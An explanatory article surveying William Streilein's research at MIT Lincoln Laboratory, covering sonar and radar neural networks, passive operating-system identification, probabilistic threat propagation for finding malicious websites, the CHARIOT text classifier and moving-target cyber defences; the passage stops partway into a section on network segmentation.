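# William Streilein's research at MIT Lincoln Laboratory on cyber analytics and machine learning

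## Streilein's career at Lincoln Laboratory and the work of his group

William Streilein is a computer scientist who worked for 23 years at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre in Lexington, Massachusetts, and led its Cyber Analytics and Decision Systems Group. In 2022 he became the first chief technology officer of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which gives direction on data and AI across the US Department of Defense. His research is of interest largely because of that appointment. He came to the job after spending much of his career on computer security, where the evidence is noisy, real attacks are rare and attackers change their tactics.

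Cyber analytics applies statistics and machine learning to records of computer and network activity to find attacks and help defenders decide how to respond. The work Streilein co-authored or led includes methods for finding malicious websites from their links to known malicious sites, defences that keep changing the system under attack, and a 2019 study of AI for national security.

### The laboratory and its sponsors

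Lincoln Laboratory is a federally funded research and development centre run by MIT. According to Zissman and Cunningham's *Cyber Security Research at Lincoln Laboratory* (2016), its cyber research had by then served the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and law enforcement for more than fifteen years. The funding agency varies by project. The Federal Aviation Administration funded a 2003 study that Streilein co-authored, a research team at the National Security Agency funded another in 2015, and the Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering supported the material in a talk he gave in 2018.

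Much of the laboratory's work for these sponsors is never published. Some of it is secret, and even an unclassified account of a defence can help an attacker, so work for military sponsors normally needs clearance before release. The 2018 slides carry a notice of this clearance. Zissman and Cunningham listed six technical challenges for the laboratory, including finding ways into adversaries' computer systems. The journal issue they were introducing had articles on four of the six, but not on that one. They gave no reason, but it was probably secrecy. The public record of Streilein's work is therefore incomplete, and it probably under-represents whatever ran on live military networks.

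### Sonar, radar and two kinds of error

Streilein came to security from other fields. According to his official CDAO biography, *Dr. William (Bill) Streilein*, he took a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Austin College, studied electronic and computer music for a master's at the University of Miami, and earned his doctorate at Boston University, in cognitive and neural systems. He also spent nine years as a software engineer at private companies. Potomac Officers Club's *William Streilein* names four of them, including Wellfleet Communications, which made network routers, and PictureTel, which made video-conferencing equipment.

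The Boston department specialised in neural networks built on theories of how brains learn, and Streilein's first papers applied one family of them, called ARTMAP, to military sensors. In *ARTMAP-FTR*, Carpenter and Streilein (1998) trained such a network to recognise underwater objects from sonar echoes. The Navy had suspended six objects in water (two shaped like mines, a drum, two rocks and a waterlogged log) and recorded echoes from each at 72 angles. Carpenter and Streilein used half of the angles to train the network and tested it on the other half, giving it three echoes at a time. It identified the right object in 91.6 per cent of tests, compared with 87.0 per cent for the best earlier system on the same task. Because the same six objects were used for training and testing, the result shows that the network could recognise familiar objects from new angles, but not whether it could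 recognise new objects.

A simpler version of the task, telling man-made objects from natural ones, illustrates two measures that are central to most of the later security research. The network correctly flagged 102 of the 108 test inputs from man-made objects, giving a *detection rate* (the share of sought items that are flagged) of 94 per cent. It also flagged 9 of the 108 inputs from natural objects, all from one smooth granite rock, giving a *false-alarm rate* (the share of harmless items that are flagged) of 8 per cent. The network flags an object when its score passes a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates, and at zero the network flags everything.

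In the sonar test half of the inputs were man-made, so 102 of the 111 flagged items were correct. Network traffic is nothing like that. Suppose a program with the same two rates watches 100,000 connections in a day, of which 10 are attacks. It catches about nine of the ten. It also raises about 8,300 false alarms, and an analyst who works through the list will find one real attack in roughly 900 alerts. In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of items that are malicious, the share of alerts that are genuine is

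*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, the share of alerts that are genuine depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, *f*. In this example, *f* would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent for half of the alerts to be genuine.

In *A Study of Gaps in Network Knowledge Synthesis* (2015), a review of published research on network defence, Baah, Okhravi, Streilein and two colleagues wrote that operators will abandon a security tool if they must sift through many false positives to reach one true detection. This is the judgement of experienced researchers, not a measurement. An earlier laboratory paper, *Detecting low-profile probes and novel denial-of-service attacks* (2001), dealt with attackers who survey a network slowly, sending a few packets over a long period to escape notice. Its detector attached a confidence level to each alarm, so analysts could choose how many false alarms to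 accept for a given number of detections.

Streilein had been interested in where to set the threshold since his Boston years. *Threshold Determination for ARTMAP-FD Familiarity Discrimination* (Carpenter, Rubin and Streilein, 1997) addresses this question for a network that can leave an input unclassified. A classifier trained on ten types of aircraft will ordinarily assign an eleventh type to one of the ten. ARTMAP-FD first measures how familiar the input is. During training, the network encloses the examples of each category in a box, in a space with one dimension for each measured feature. A new input inside the box of its best-matching category has a familiarity of 1, and the value drops as the input lies farther outside. If the familiarity is below the threshold, the network makes no prediction.

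Granger, Grossberg and colleagues, in *Familiarity Discrimination of Radar Pulses*, tested this on 800 pulses from 12 ship-borne navigation radars, training the network on nine radars and testing it on all twelve. The network recognised 95 per cent of the pulses from familiar radars as familiar and misclassified 2 per cent of those from unfamiliar radars as familiar. A standard method, which compares each pulse with its nearest stored example, misclassified 13 or 14 per cent of the unfamiliar pulses. Comparing each pulse with 25 neighbours reduced that to 2 per cent too, so the network's main advantage over this version was that it used less memory, the equivalent of 21 stored patterns rather than 446.

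In one method, the authors set the threshold at the value that gave the largest gap between the two rates on a separate set of data. This rule gives a percentage point of either rate the same weight, which is reasonable for radars in roughly equal numbers but would work very badly for the 100,000 connections above. The authors noted that the right choice depends on how serious each kind of error is.

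### Listening to network traffic

Streilein joined Lincoln Laboratory in 1998. Before moving to cyber security, he worked in its Sensor Exploitation Group on systems that learn to recognise things in images combined from several sensors. By 2003 he was applying pattern recognition to networks. In *Passive operating system identification from TCP/IP packet headers* (2003), Richard Lippmann, David Fried, Keith Piwowarski and Streilein examined whether a defender can identify a machine's operating system just by listening to its traffic.

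The practical reason for identifying operating systems was again to help analysts deal with false alarms. An attack on a flaw in Windows cannot succeed against a machine that runs Solaris, so analysts can leave an alert about such an attack until later. On one large network, knowing only whether each web server ran Windows, Solaris or some kind of Unix would have let analysts give low priority to between 33 and 87 per cent of the alerts about break-in attempts from outside. Defenders can also learn this by sending test queries to every machine, but these scans take time, use bandwidth and cause some devices to halt.

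Listening works because the packets that open an internet connection contain settings that the standards leave partly to the programmer. One is the "time to live", the number of routers a packet may pass before the network discards it. Most systems start it at a power of two and each router subtracts one, so a listener can recover the original by rounding the observed number up to the next power of two. The best open-source tool of the day, ettercap, compared ten such features with a library of 1,093 examples and gave a confident answer only when all ten matched one exactly.

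Streilein and his colleagues tested ettercap's method on traffic from their own network, after logging in to each machine to confirm its operating system. Of 177 examples, the method rejected 107 as unknown and mislabelled 21 of the remaining 70. Some of those errors were unavoidable because certain versions of Windows produced identical packets. The researchers then replaced the exact match with a vote among the three most similar stored examples. This rejected nothing and reduced the overall error, counting rejections as errors, from about 72 to about 50 per cent. When they merged the 75 operating-system names into nine broader classes, the error fell to roughly 10 per cent, and to nearly zero if the program could reject the least certain tenth of the packets.

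Much of that improvement comes from asking an easier question, though the easier question is often enough for sorting alerts. The more serious limit is the stated assumption that nobody has changed the default settings. Changing them is simple, and some people already recommended it as a way to mislead this kind of tool. The test network was also small, with 83 machines. A later laboratory tool, *PANEMOTO* (2007), used passive listening to make a clickable map of a network's devices and the connections between them.

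### Leading the group, and the question of credit

Streilein led the Cyber Analytics and Decision Systems Group, where he managed research programmes in cyber security. A biography from those years, in SoS-VO's *Future of Cyber Security Enabled by AI*, lists his interests as machine learning for security, numerical measures of how secure a system is, moving-target techniques, and automated ways to identify the computers a government mission depends on. By March 2021 he had moved to the laboratory's Biotechnology and Human Systems Division. There, according to NDIA's conference biography *Dr. William W. Streilein*, he helped plan programmes in bioengineering and biodefence and promoted the use of AI in them.

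The laboratory has since renamed his former group. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Operations and Analysis Technology* describes a unit that protects critical infrastructure, builds tools for the military's cyber operators and estimates the risk that an adversary's attacks pose to national security missions. Its work on estimating risk and extracting findings from cyber data continues what the group did under Streilein.

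It is hard to say how much of the research is Streilein's own. Potomac Officers Club credits him as lead author or co-author of more than 30 papers and chapters, but in those relevant here he is usually listed in the middle or last. He is the last of four authors on both the radar and the operating-system papers, and the second of three on Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer's *Moving Target Techniques* (2016), a survey of defences that keep changing. Author order is not a reliable guide to his role. Some laboratories list the senior person who ran the project last, but the 2015 review lists its five authors alphabetically, which puts Streilein last regardless of his contribution.

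The radar neural network extends fuzzy ARTMAP, a design that Gail Carpenter, Stephen Grossberg and others published in 1992. A group leader shapes research by finding money, choosing among projects and presenting results to sponsors, but credit for inventing a method belongs to everyone listed as an author on its paper.

### How Streilein framed the problem in 2018

Streilein's clearest account of the purpose of the group's research is *Teaming with the AI Cyber Warrior* (Streilein, 2018), a set of slides from March 2018. It begins with three surfaces that an attacker can target: users, systems and data. An attacker can compromise users by stealing or guessing passwords or by sending deceptive emails, or may already be an insider. Systems can arrive compromised, with counterfeit parts or malicious code inserted along the supply chain. Attacks through data use input that makes a sound program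 misbehave, such as a database query with a command hidden in it.

He then set out attack and defence as two parallel sequences. The attacker studies the target, engages it, maintains a presence inside it, then achieves the intended effect and assesses the damage. The defender identifies what needs protection, protects it, detects attacks, responds and recovers. In the military version, recovery includes continuing the mission during the attack. Detection is only one of the defender's five tasks, although machine learning had been applied there first.

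The slides used figures, now dated and largely from security companies, to show that defenders were slower than attackers. About 250,000 new malicious programs appeared every day. Intruders took three days to gain access, and victims took 99 days to notice. Attackers could compromise a newly connected household device in two minutes. The slides also cited a projection, which deserves less weight than the other figures, that cyber attacks would cost $2.1 trillion in 2019. A chart showed that since 1980 attack tools had become more sophisticated while the people using them needed less skill.

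From this Streilein drew five challenges:

- malicious software was multiplying;
- defenders found it hard to identify which of their assets were critical;
- the volume of data overwhelmed them;
- analysis and response were still manual;
- attackers would make use of AI.

The fourth is much of the reason the others matter. If a person has to read every alert and decide on every response, more malware and more data lengthen the queue, and an attacker who automates lengthens it further.

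The projects in the talk mostly addressed that bottleneck. CHARIOT, a text classifier, was meant to filter out irrelevant material for analysts. CASCADE simulated an adapting attacker to choose a defence, and CyMIA was a proposed assistant that would answer questions in ordinary language about protecting a network. The closing slide's list of continuing and future research still included the second challenge, finding out which computers a mission depends on, but nothing specifically about attackers who use AI.

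## Finding malicious websites from their links to known ones

Many organisations protect their staff with a blacklist, a list of sites or internet addresses known to be malicious. However, a site has often served malicious content for several days before it appears on a blacklist. Carter, Idika and Streilein (2013), in *Probabilistic Threat Propagation for Malicious Activity Detection*, proposed a way to shorten that delay by using the sites on a blacklist to find other malicious ones.

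Their method, PTP, relies on attackers reusing their servers. A site name leads to one or more IP addresses, the numerical addresses of the machines that host the site, and one address may host many malicious sites. A known malicious site can therefore serve as a *tip* for finding others. PTP gives every site a threat score between 0 and 1 instead of blocking everything at the tip's address, because hosting companies put thousands of unrelated sites on a single address. The operator decides how high a score has to be to raise an alert.

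### Passing suspicion along a graph

PTP works on a graph that links each site name to the IP addresses it leads to. The method does not use page content, the spelling of names or visitor behaviour. Threat scores spread from the tips along the links, so that each address's score is roughly the average of its sites' scores, and vice versa.

Simple averaging has a flaw, which Carter and colleagues call direct feedback. Suppose tip A has a link to B, and B has a link to C. All of C's threat came from B. If B now counts C as a suspicious neighbour, B's score rises because of threat that B itself sent out. To prevent this, PTP defines a node's score by the threat its neighbours would have if the node itself were harmless:

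*P*(*i*) = Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) × *P*(*j*, if *i* is harmless).

The sum runs over the neighbours *j* of node *i*. The weight *w*(*i*, *j*) is 1 divided by the number of neighbours *i* has, so the weights add up to 1.

An exact solution needs a separate value for every pair of nodes, or about 16 billion values for the graph in the 2013 experiment. The authors therefore used an approximation that subtracts from each neighbour's score whatever the node had just passed to it:

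new *P*(*i*) = Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) × [*P*(*j*) − *C*(*i*, *j*)].

Here *C*(*i*, *j*) is the part of *j*'s current score that came directly from *i* in the previous round. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Give each tip a fixed score that reflects confidence in it, such as 1 for a site labelled malicious and 0.5 for one labelled suspicious. Give every other node 0.
2. For each node, take the score of each neighbour, subtract what the node itself contributed to it, and multiply by the weight.
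3. Add up the results to get the node's new score, and record how much came from each neighbour.
4. Return the tips to their fixed scores and erase the record of what they received, since their scores do not depend on their neighbours.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the scores stop changing.

On graphs of more than 100,000 nodes, this usually took fewer than 50 rounds and only seconds on ordinary hardware. The subtraction cancels only the threat that comes straight back. Threat can still return by a longer loop, for example when two sites share the same two addresses. The method does not correct for these loops because the amount that returns shrinks quickly with each step.

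### One bad site among fourteen

One blacklisted site in the data shared a hosting company's address with 13 other sites, none of them on the blacklist. One of the 13 belonged to the Home Builders Association of Massachusetts.

The address has 14 neighbours, each with a weight of 1/14. The blacklisted site has a score of 1, so it contributes 1/14 to the address. Each of the other 13 sites has the address as its only neighbour, so it receives the address's whole score, 1/14 or 0.0714. In the next round, these sites add nothing to the address's score because all of their threat came from the address and is subtracted. The address and the 13 sites therefore stay at 1/14.

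Without the subtraction, the 13 sites would add to the address's score, which would then raise theirs. If *p* is the score at which they all settle, then

*p* = 1/14 + 13*p*/14,

and the only solution is *p* = 1. The address climbs from 0.071 to 0.138 and 0.199, passes 0.5 on the tenth trip around the loop, and ends up level with the blacklisted site. The builders' association would look as dangerous as the known offender.

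Earlier methods avoided this outcome by damping the threat, or shrinking it by a constant factor at every step. Damped scores stay below 1, but they depend on the factor and the shape of the graph, so they can only rank sites against each other. A ranking is enough for an analyst who works down a list, but awkward for an operator who wants an alert only when a score passes a fixed level.

If an address hosts two sites and one is a tip, the weights are 1/2 and the other site scores 0.5. Adding a third site, also unlisted, lowers the score to 1/3. In general, a site with a single address scores the share of that address's sites that are tips, provided the other sites have no further addresses. The score is a reasonable measure of suspicion. Carter and colleagues call it a probability, but they did not check whether about half of the sites that score 0.5 are malicious.

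### The 2013 experiment

The data came from a medium-sized organisation's web proxy, the server that handles its staff's web requests. A McAfee database labelled some of the requested sites as trusted, suspicious or malicious. The authors drew their blacklist from 65 days of these labels and combined it with all the traffic from the last day. The resulting graph had 77,813 site names, 2,100 of them blacklisted, and 48,921 IP addresses.

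They then hid a random half of the blacklist, used the other half as tips and measured how many of the hidden sites PTP could recover. They did this for 20 random splits and counted every site outside the blacklist as harmless. For comparison, they ran dynamic membership propagation, an earlier method that uses damping, with the settings that worked best for it.

| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Average detections | Average false alarms |
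|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTP | 87% | 0.035% | 178 | 30 |
| Earlier method, same false-alarm rate | 53% | 0.035% | 109 | 30 |
| Earlier method, same detection rate | 87% | 0.17% | 178 | 129 |

About six in seven of PTP's alerts were correct. The two methods in the comparison differed only in how they handled feedback, so the gap between their results is good evidence that the subtraction helps.

These results used a threshold of 0.49. Detection rises sharply as the threshold drops past 0.5, because an unlisted site that shares an address with exactly one tip scores 0.5. Much of the success therefore comes from pairs of sites on one server, the simplest case. A cruder rule that flags a site whenever at least half of the sites on its address are blacklisted would also catch those pairs, but the paper does not compare its method with such a rule.

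PTP's 87 per cent detection rate is only for the hidden malicious sites that were reachable from a tip in the graph of labelled sites. Half of the blacklist, about 1,050 sites, was hidden, but only about 205 of these were reachable, and the test left out the rest. The 178 detections are about 17 per cent of all 1,050 hidden sites. PTP will miss an attacker who shares no servers with a known malicious site.

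The graph came from proxy logs, so PTP also could not score a site or warn about it until somebody in the organisation had tried to visit it.

In a second run, the authors used the whole blacklist as tips, as an operator would. PTP flagged 63 more sites. Many had names that were common misspellings of USA Today, YouTube or JetBlue, a trick for stealing passwords or earning advertising money from people who mistype an address. The USA Today imitation shared an IP address with blacklisted imitations of Fidelity and American Express. McAfee's service later blacklisted many of the 63, some weeks or months after PTP flagged them. The authors gave no exact count and called this evidence anecdotal. The second run was still closer to real use than the first test, in which PTP had to recover names already on the blacklist.

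*Probabilistic Threat Propagation for Network Security* (2014), a longer journal article by the same three authors, extended the method to botnets, groups of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely. This version looks for infected machines inside the defender's network as well as malicious sites outside it.

### From one organisation to the whole internet

A decade later, a group at the Technical University of Munich applied PTP to data from internet scans, which didn't depend on anyone visiting a site. For *Propagating Threat Scores With a TLS Ecosystem Graph Model* (2024), Sosnowski, Sattler and colleagues ran 13 monthly scans from January 2023 to find servers that use TLS, the encryption behind "https" web addresses. Their graphs also included certificates, the files servers present to prove their identity. The January 2024 graph had about 900 million nodes.

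They changed how threat spreads because the owner of a site chooses its IP address, but the owner of an address cannot stop a malicious site from pointing to it. In their version, threat spreads from a malicious address to the sites that point to it, but not from a malicious site to its address. Threat therefore no longer spreads between two sites on the same server unless something else connects them, such as a shared certificate.

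Over the year PTP flagged 557 domains and 11 IP addresses an average of about three months before they appeared on the blacklist that had supplied the tips. The success rate depended heavily on the list. With a list of botnet control servers, the best month produced ten suspect addresses, four of which later appeared on the list. With a list of phishing sites, only 0.4 to 4 per cent of the flagged domains later appeared on it. These rates somewhat overstate PTP's performance, because Sosnowski and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the same 13 months.

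Flagged domains that never appeared on the phishing list may still have been harmful, because the list included only sites that somebody had reported. Other flags were clearly mistakes. When the list included a single page on Google's site-building service, the graph labeled the whole service malicious, which raised the threat scores of small websites that redirected their visitors there. The paper recommends using high scores as a starting point for investigation, not as proof.

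They also considered how an attacker might evade detection. Giving every malicious operation its own address, domain and certificate would work, but this is difficult to keep up, and one slip can expose the connection. An attacker could instead pad a certificate with many domain names to dilute the score, as the 13 harmless sites did by accident in the 2013 example. However, the padded certificate would look unusual, and other methods could detect it.

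### Replacing the fixed rule with a learned one

PTP passes a single number along each link by a fixed formula and cannot learn from past cases which links matter most. Researchers in Prague tried twice to improve on this. In *Finding New Malicious Domains Using Variational Bayes on Large-Scale Computer Network Data*, Létal, Šmídl and colleagues (2015) linked domains that shared registration details such as an e-mail address. They estimated each domain's risk with a statistical model and tested it on the following month's traffic. Their model generally did better than PTP at false-alarm rates below 1 per cent, though neither method was better at every rate.

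In *Malicious Internet Entity Detection Using Local Graph Inference*, Mandlík, Pevný and colleagues (2024) replaced the formula with a neural network that learns from a site's immediate neighbours. Cisco supplied weekly data from 2019. Each week's data covered roughly 600,000 domains, of which 500 to 650 were known to be malicious. For a fair comparison, the researchers first gave both methods only one type of link, between computers and the domains they had contacted.

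They measured average precision, which is roughly the share of alerts that are genuine, averaged over all levels of detection. PTP scored between 0.12 and 0.15 in the three test weeks, and the best of three network designs scored between 0.22 and 0.24. The two performed the same at false-alarm rates below 0.01 per cent, a range that matters a great deal when fewer than one domain in a thousand is malicious. This type of link is much weaker evidence than a shared server, because a person who visits one malicious site also visits many harmless ones, so PTP's low scores are consistent with the 2013 results.

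The larger gain came from more data. With eleven types of link, including IP addresses, certificates and registration records, the standard version of the network reached 0.64 to 0.69. PTP cannot combine different types of link. When Mandlík and colleagues tested the network only on malicious domains whose labels had not been used in training, the figure fell to between 0.45 and 0.47, partly because the test then contained fewer malicious domains. Pevný and Šmídl worked on both the 2015 and the 2024 studies, each of which found that its own method outperformed PTP.

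Researchers are still developing ways to search outward from known malicious sites. *MANTIS* (2025) automatically builds a graph around newly reported attack domains. Of the previously unknown domains it reached, 16.65 per cent were flagged as malicious by at least one security engine on the scanning service VirusTotal, though a single engine's verdict is weak confirmation. *DNS-GT* (2026) relies more on learned models. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to represent domain names based on the queries computers make for them.

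### CHARIOT and the search for hacker discussions

CHARIOT, the text classifier in Streilein's 2018 talk, looks for early warnings in what people write online. The main account of it is *Finding Malicious Cyber Discussions in Social Media* (Lippmann, Campbell and colleagues, 2016). Its six authors included members of Streilein's group and the laboratory's Human Language Technology Group, but not Streilein. They thank him and Carter for helping to start the programme. Streilein and Carter later co-wrote a workshop paper with five others, *Toward Finding Malicious Cyber Discussions in Social Media* (Lippman, Weller-Fahy and colleagues, 2017).

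CHARIOT reduces words to their stems, so that "hacks" and "hacked" both become "hack". It counts each stem in a discussion and gives less weight to those that occur in many discussions. Logistic regression then combines the evidence from all the words into a probability that the discussion is about cyber security. The researchers trained and tested CHARIOT on about 200,000 discussions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 59,000 from Reddit and the posts of 627 Twitter users.

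The target was to miss fewer than 10 per cent of the relevant discussions with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. CHARIOT met it on all three sources, although on Reddit it needed discussions of more than 200 words. An older tool that counted 200 keywords missed about 60 per cent at the same false-alarm rate. It was also easily misled, for example by the word "infected" in discussions of bacteria.

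In another test the researchers trained CHARIOT only on posts from before April 2014, when Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, became public. CHARIOT detected 86 per cent of 106 later discussions of the flaw, although the name was not in its training posts, because people described the flaw in familiar security terms. The keyword tool detected 5 per cent. CHARIOT's miss rate stayed below about 20 per cent for a year without retraining. A shorter paper of the same title, by Lippmann, Weller-Fahy and colleagues, gives a miss rate below 10 per cent, but it averages over a range that allows more false alarms.

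How useful CHARIOT is to an analyst depends on where the posts come from. If 5 per cent of the discussions in a source are relevant, at least 83 per cent of those that CHARIOT passes on will be relevant too. If only 1 per cent are, about half will be. Analysts therefore have to choose promising forums first. CHARIOT was also less accurate in preliminary tests when the researchers trained it on one site and used it on another.

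The labels are a more basic limitation. Lippmann and colleagues labelled Stack Exchange and Reddit discussions by topic, and used posts by 127 security experts as their positive examples from Twitter. CHARIOT learned to recognise discussion of computer security, which includes many conversations among defenders. Its tests did not measure whether it could distinguish a criminal planning an attack from an administrator trying to prevent one.

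## Defences that keep changing, tested against attackers that learn

Searching outward from known malicious sites works only against attackers who reuse something. Streilein and his colleagues also studied a defence that needs no record of the attacker. It changes the system it protects, so that what an attacker has learned about the system goes out of date.

Attackers can easily study ordinary systems in advance because the systems are identical and rarely change. Millions of machines may run the same version of a popular program. An attacker can get a copy, take time to search it for a flaw and write an *exploit*, a program or input that uses the flaw to break in. The exploit will probably work on the other machines too. Because an attacker often needs only one flaw, the defender has to find and fix them all. Attackers can also get a copy of security software and adjust an attack until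 the software no longer detects it.

A *moving-target defence* makes this preparation less useful by changing or randomizing parts of the system. Streilein co-wrote three surveys of such defences, all with Hamed Okhravi as first author. *Survey of Cyber Moving Targets* (Okhravi, Rabe and colleagues, 2013) catalogued the techniques, with the costs and weaknesses of each. *Finding Focus in the Blur of Moving-Target Techniques* (Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues, 2014) condensed this into an article, and the 2016 survey updated it.

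### Five things to change

The surveys sort the defences by the part of the system that changes.

| What changes | Example | Benefit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Giving machines new IP addresses at short intervals | Malware that carries a fixed list of addresses misses its targets | Public servers must stay easy to find, and users can still open a malicious page |
| Platform (operating system and hardware) | Moving a running application between operating systems | An exploit for one platform may fail on the next | Each added platform brings its own flaws |
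| Runtime environment | Loading a program at random places in memory | Attackers don't know where to find the code they want to misuse | A leak of the memory layout undoes it |
| Software | Compiling many variants of one program | An exploit for one copy rarely works on the others | It needs the source code, and variants may run more slowly |
| Data | Scrambling the numbers that identify users | An intruder who inserts an administrator's number gives themselves away | Few standard formats exist, and code for extra ones may have flaws |

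By 2014 only memory randomization was widely used. It was standard on all major desktop operating systems, under the name address space layout randomization (ASLR). Okhravi and colleagues found no data technique in real use, and most of the other proposals existed only in academic papers.

They also warned that changing platforms can make a system less secure. Suppose an application moves among three operating systems. An attacker who wants to keep a service down for a long time has to break all three, but one who needs only a moment's control, perhaps to trigger physical damage, has more choice than a single fixed system would offer. That attacker can write an exploit for the weakest of the three and wait until the application moves to it.

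### Thirty attackers and five operating systems

In *Adaptive Attacker Strategy Development Against Moving Target Cyber Defenses*, Winterrose, Carter and colleagues (2014) used a simulation of platform rotation to study the order in which a defender should rotate operating systems when the attacker learns from experience. Streilein was the last of the four authors. Two earlier groups had reached different answers, one favouring random choice and the other a fixed cycle of dissimilar systems. Both had assumed that attackers could write exploits only for systems they had already seen, a restriction the 2014 study dropped.

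In each round of the game, the defender runs one operating system, and the attacker tries every exploit finished so far and puts one unit of work into an exploit they choose. All the exploits are *zero-days*, which use flaws the defender doesn't know about. Each takes about 25 rounds of work, but the exact number varies and the attacker learns it only on finishing. Any further work on a finished exploit is wasted. The attacker earns nothing until three attacks in a row have succeeded, and then scores in every round until one fails. This rule represents attacks that take time, such as copying data out over a slow connection.

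The defender follows one of two schedules. The random schedule picks any of five systems, except the one that has just run. The fixed cycle repeats Fedora, Debian and FreeBSD, chosen because their code differs most. An exploit always works on the system it was written for. On any other system, its chance of working equals the similarity of the two systems' code, which the researchers measured with a software-comparison tool:

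| | CentOS | Fedora | Debian | Gentoo | FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CentOS | 1 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Fedora | 0.66 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Debian | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Gentoo | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.03 |
| FreeBSD | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1 |

FreeBSD stands apart because it descends from Unix, while the other four are versions of Linux.

The attacker was a population of 30 strategies. Each strategy had 16 states, and the current state determined which exploit the attacker worked on. The strategy then moved to another state depending on which system had appeared and whether the attack had worked. The strategies started random and improved through a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. After every strategy had played a full game, the program copied the best ones into the next generation. It produced the rest by combining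 pairs of successful strategies and making random changes. The researchers ran this for 100 generations, repeated the process 100 times and averaged the results.

Within a few generations, attackers facing the cycle were putting most of their work into FreeBSD, while those facing random choice were avoiding it. The similarity scores explain both results. Any three consecutive rounds of the cycle include FreeBSD once. An attacker with exploits for Fedora and Debian always gets through those two systems but has only about a 7 per cent chance against FreeBSD. An attacker with exploits for Fedora and FreeBSD has about a 61 per cent chance against Debian, the one remaining system.

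When the defender picks systems at random, about 45 per cent of three-round stretches contain no FreeBSD. An attacker with exploits for Gentoo and Debian has about a 94 per cent chance of success against each of the other two Linux systems, so this pair covers most of what the defender will run. An exploit for FreeBSD would take just as long to write but would be nearly useless in four rounds out of five.

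The better schedule depends on the length of the game. Attackers did much worse against the cycle in 75-round games, but the two schedules were close in 100-round games. In 125-round games, the cycle was the worse defence throughout.

The turning point depends on how long an exploit takes to develop. At about 25 rounds each, an attacker has all three exploits after about 75 rounds and succeeds in every later round of the cycle. A 75-round game ends at that point, but in a 125-round game the defence does nothing for the last 50 or so rounds. Attackers started scoring at around round 40 against random choice, compared with just before round 60 against the cycle. However, under random choice an attacker with only Linux exploits keeps running into FreeBSD, and after each failure needs three more successes before scoring again.

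Winterrose and colleagues therefore recommended the cycle when a defender can keep encounters short compared with the time it takes to write exploits. They also advised defenders to watch whichever system in a rotation is least like the others, since capable attackers will concentrate on it.

The simulation supports the general pattern better than any particular number. The defender keeps running the same schedule even after hundreds of successful attacks. The model assumes that an exploit takes 25 rounds, but a round has no fixed length in hours or days, so the result gives the turning point only as a multiple of the time an exploit takes. The model also assumes that the chance of an exploit carrying over equals the code similarity, and it draws the outcome afresh in every round. In reality, an exploit that fails on Debian today will usually fail on it tomorrow, because whether Debian has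 the flaw does not change at random.

### How leaks undo randomization

An attacker in the simulation can see which system is running. Memory randomization, by contrast, works only while the memory layout stays secret, and the laboratory's research showed how easily that layout leaks.

*On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014), with Streilein as the last of five authors, sets three conditions for a moving-target defence. It must move every part that an attacker could use, have too many possible positions to guess, and move at the right time. ASLR on 64-bit Linux partly failed all three. Many programs kept their main code at a fixed address, and that code alone could be enough for an attack. Shared libraries, which hold code that many programs use, had 2²⁸ (about 268 million) possible positions, but they sat at fixed distances from each other, so an attacker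 who found one had found them all. The system chose the layout only when the program started, so a leaked address stayed valid until the program closed.

Leaks can come from a flaw that makes a program reveal its memory, or from indirect signs such as how long a server takes to reply. Okhravi and colleagues reported tests of indirect leaks in the 2016 survey. The response times of Apache, then the most popular web server, closely tracked the values stored in its memory. For Linux's main system library, a single timing value let an attacker narrow 45 per cent of the functions to ten candidates or fewer, even though the software had been diversified. With a related technique that uses errors instead of timing, knowing the positions of four zero bytes identified 38 per cent of the functions exactly and narrowed 70 per cent to ten or fewer. Okhravi and two other researchers, not including Streilein,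 wrote the study behind these results.

These results are strong evidence against randomizing once and trusting the outcome. The group's answer was to randomize again before the attacker can use what has leaked. Hobson and colleagues expressed this as a formula. If *D*(*t*) is the state of the moving parts at time *t*, and an attack takes time *T*, then

*I*(*D*(*t* + *T*); *D*(*s*)) = 0 for every *s* ≤ *t*.

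Here *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The formula requires that what the attacker has seen up to time *t* gives no information about the system as it will be when the attack is complete.

Frequent changes don't protect a system if they come at the wrong time. A system that changes every minute is still exposed to an attack that takes ten seconds. Defenders usually can't see an attacker watching, so Hobson and colleagues suggested moving whenever an event could reveal information to an attacker. They called poor timing the greatest flaw they had seen in existing techniques. Re-randomizing does little against plain guessing, since it at most doubles the expected number of guesses. It is useful against leaks because an attacker who knew the old layout has to start guessing again.

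Bigelow, Hobson, Rudd, Streilein and Okhravi developed the idea in *Timely Rerandomization for Mitigating Memory Disclosures* (2015). Speed is the main practical obstacle. Among the techniques in the 2013 catalogue, the effect on speed and memory use depends heavily on design. One technique that shuffled individual functions and variables increased memory use by about 20 per cent and barely affected speed. Another, DieHard, spread data out in memory and compared several copies of it, and slowed programs by 50 to 100 per cent. Neither re-randomizes a program while it is running, which is harder because the program is still using the old addresses.

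### CASCADE and the choice of how to divide a network

Moving-target defences try to keep attackers out or make their access short-lived. *Network segmentation* limits the damage once they are in, by dividing a network into compartments, called enclaves, and restricting traffic between them. Security experts widely recommend it but give little guidance on where to put the divisions. CASCADE (Cyber Adversarial Scenario Modeling and Automated Decision Engine), a project in Streilein's 2018 talk, was meant to work that out automatically.

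The first step was to estimate how much segmentation helps. In *Quantifying the mission impact of network-level cyber defensive mitigations*, Wagner, Şahin and colleagues (2017) simulated a network of 250 devices that supported a military air operations centre. Teams of three users had to pass flight plans along a chain, which took three days without interruptions. An infected device could not be used until the defender cleaned it.

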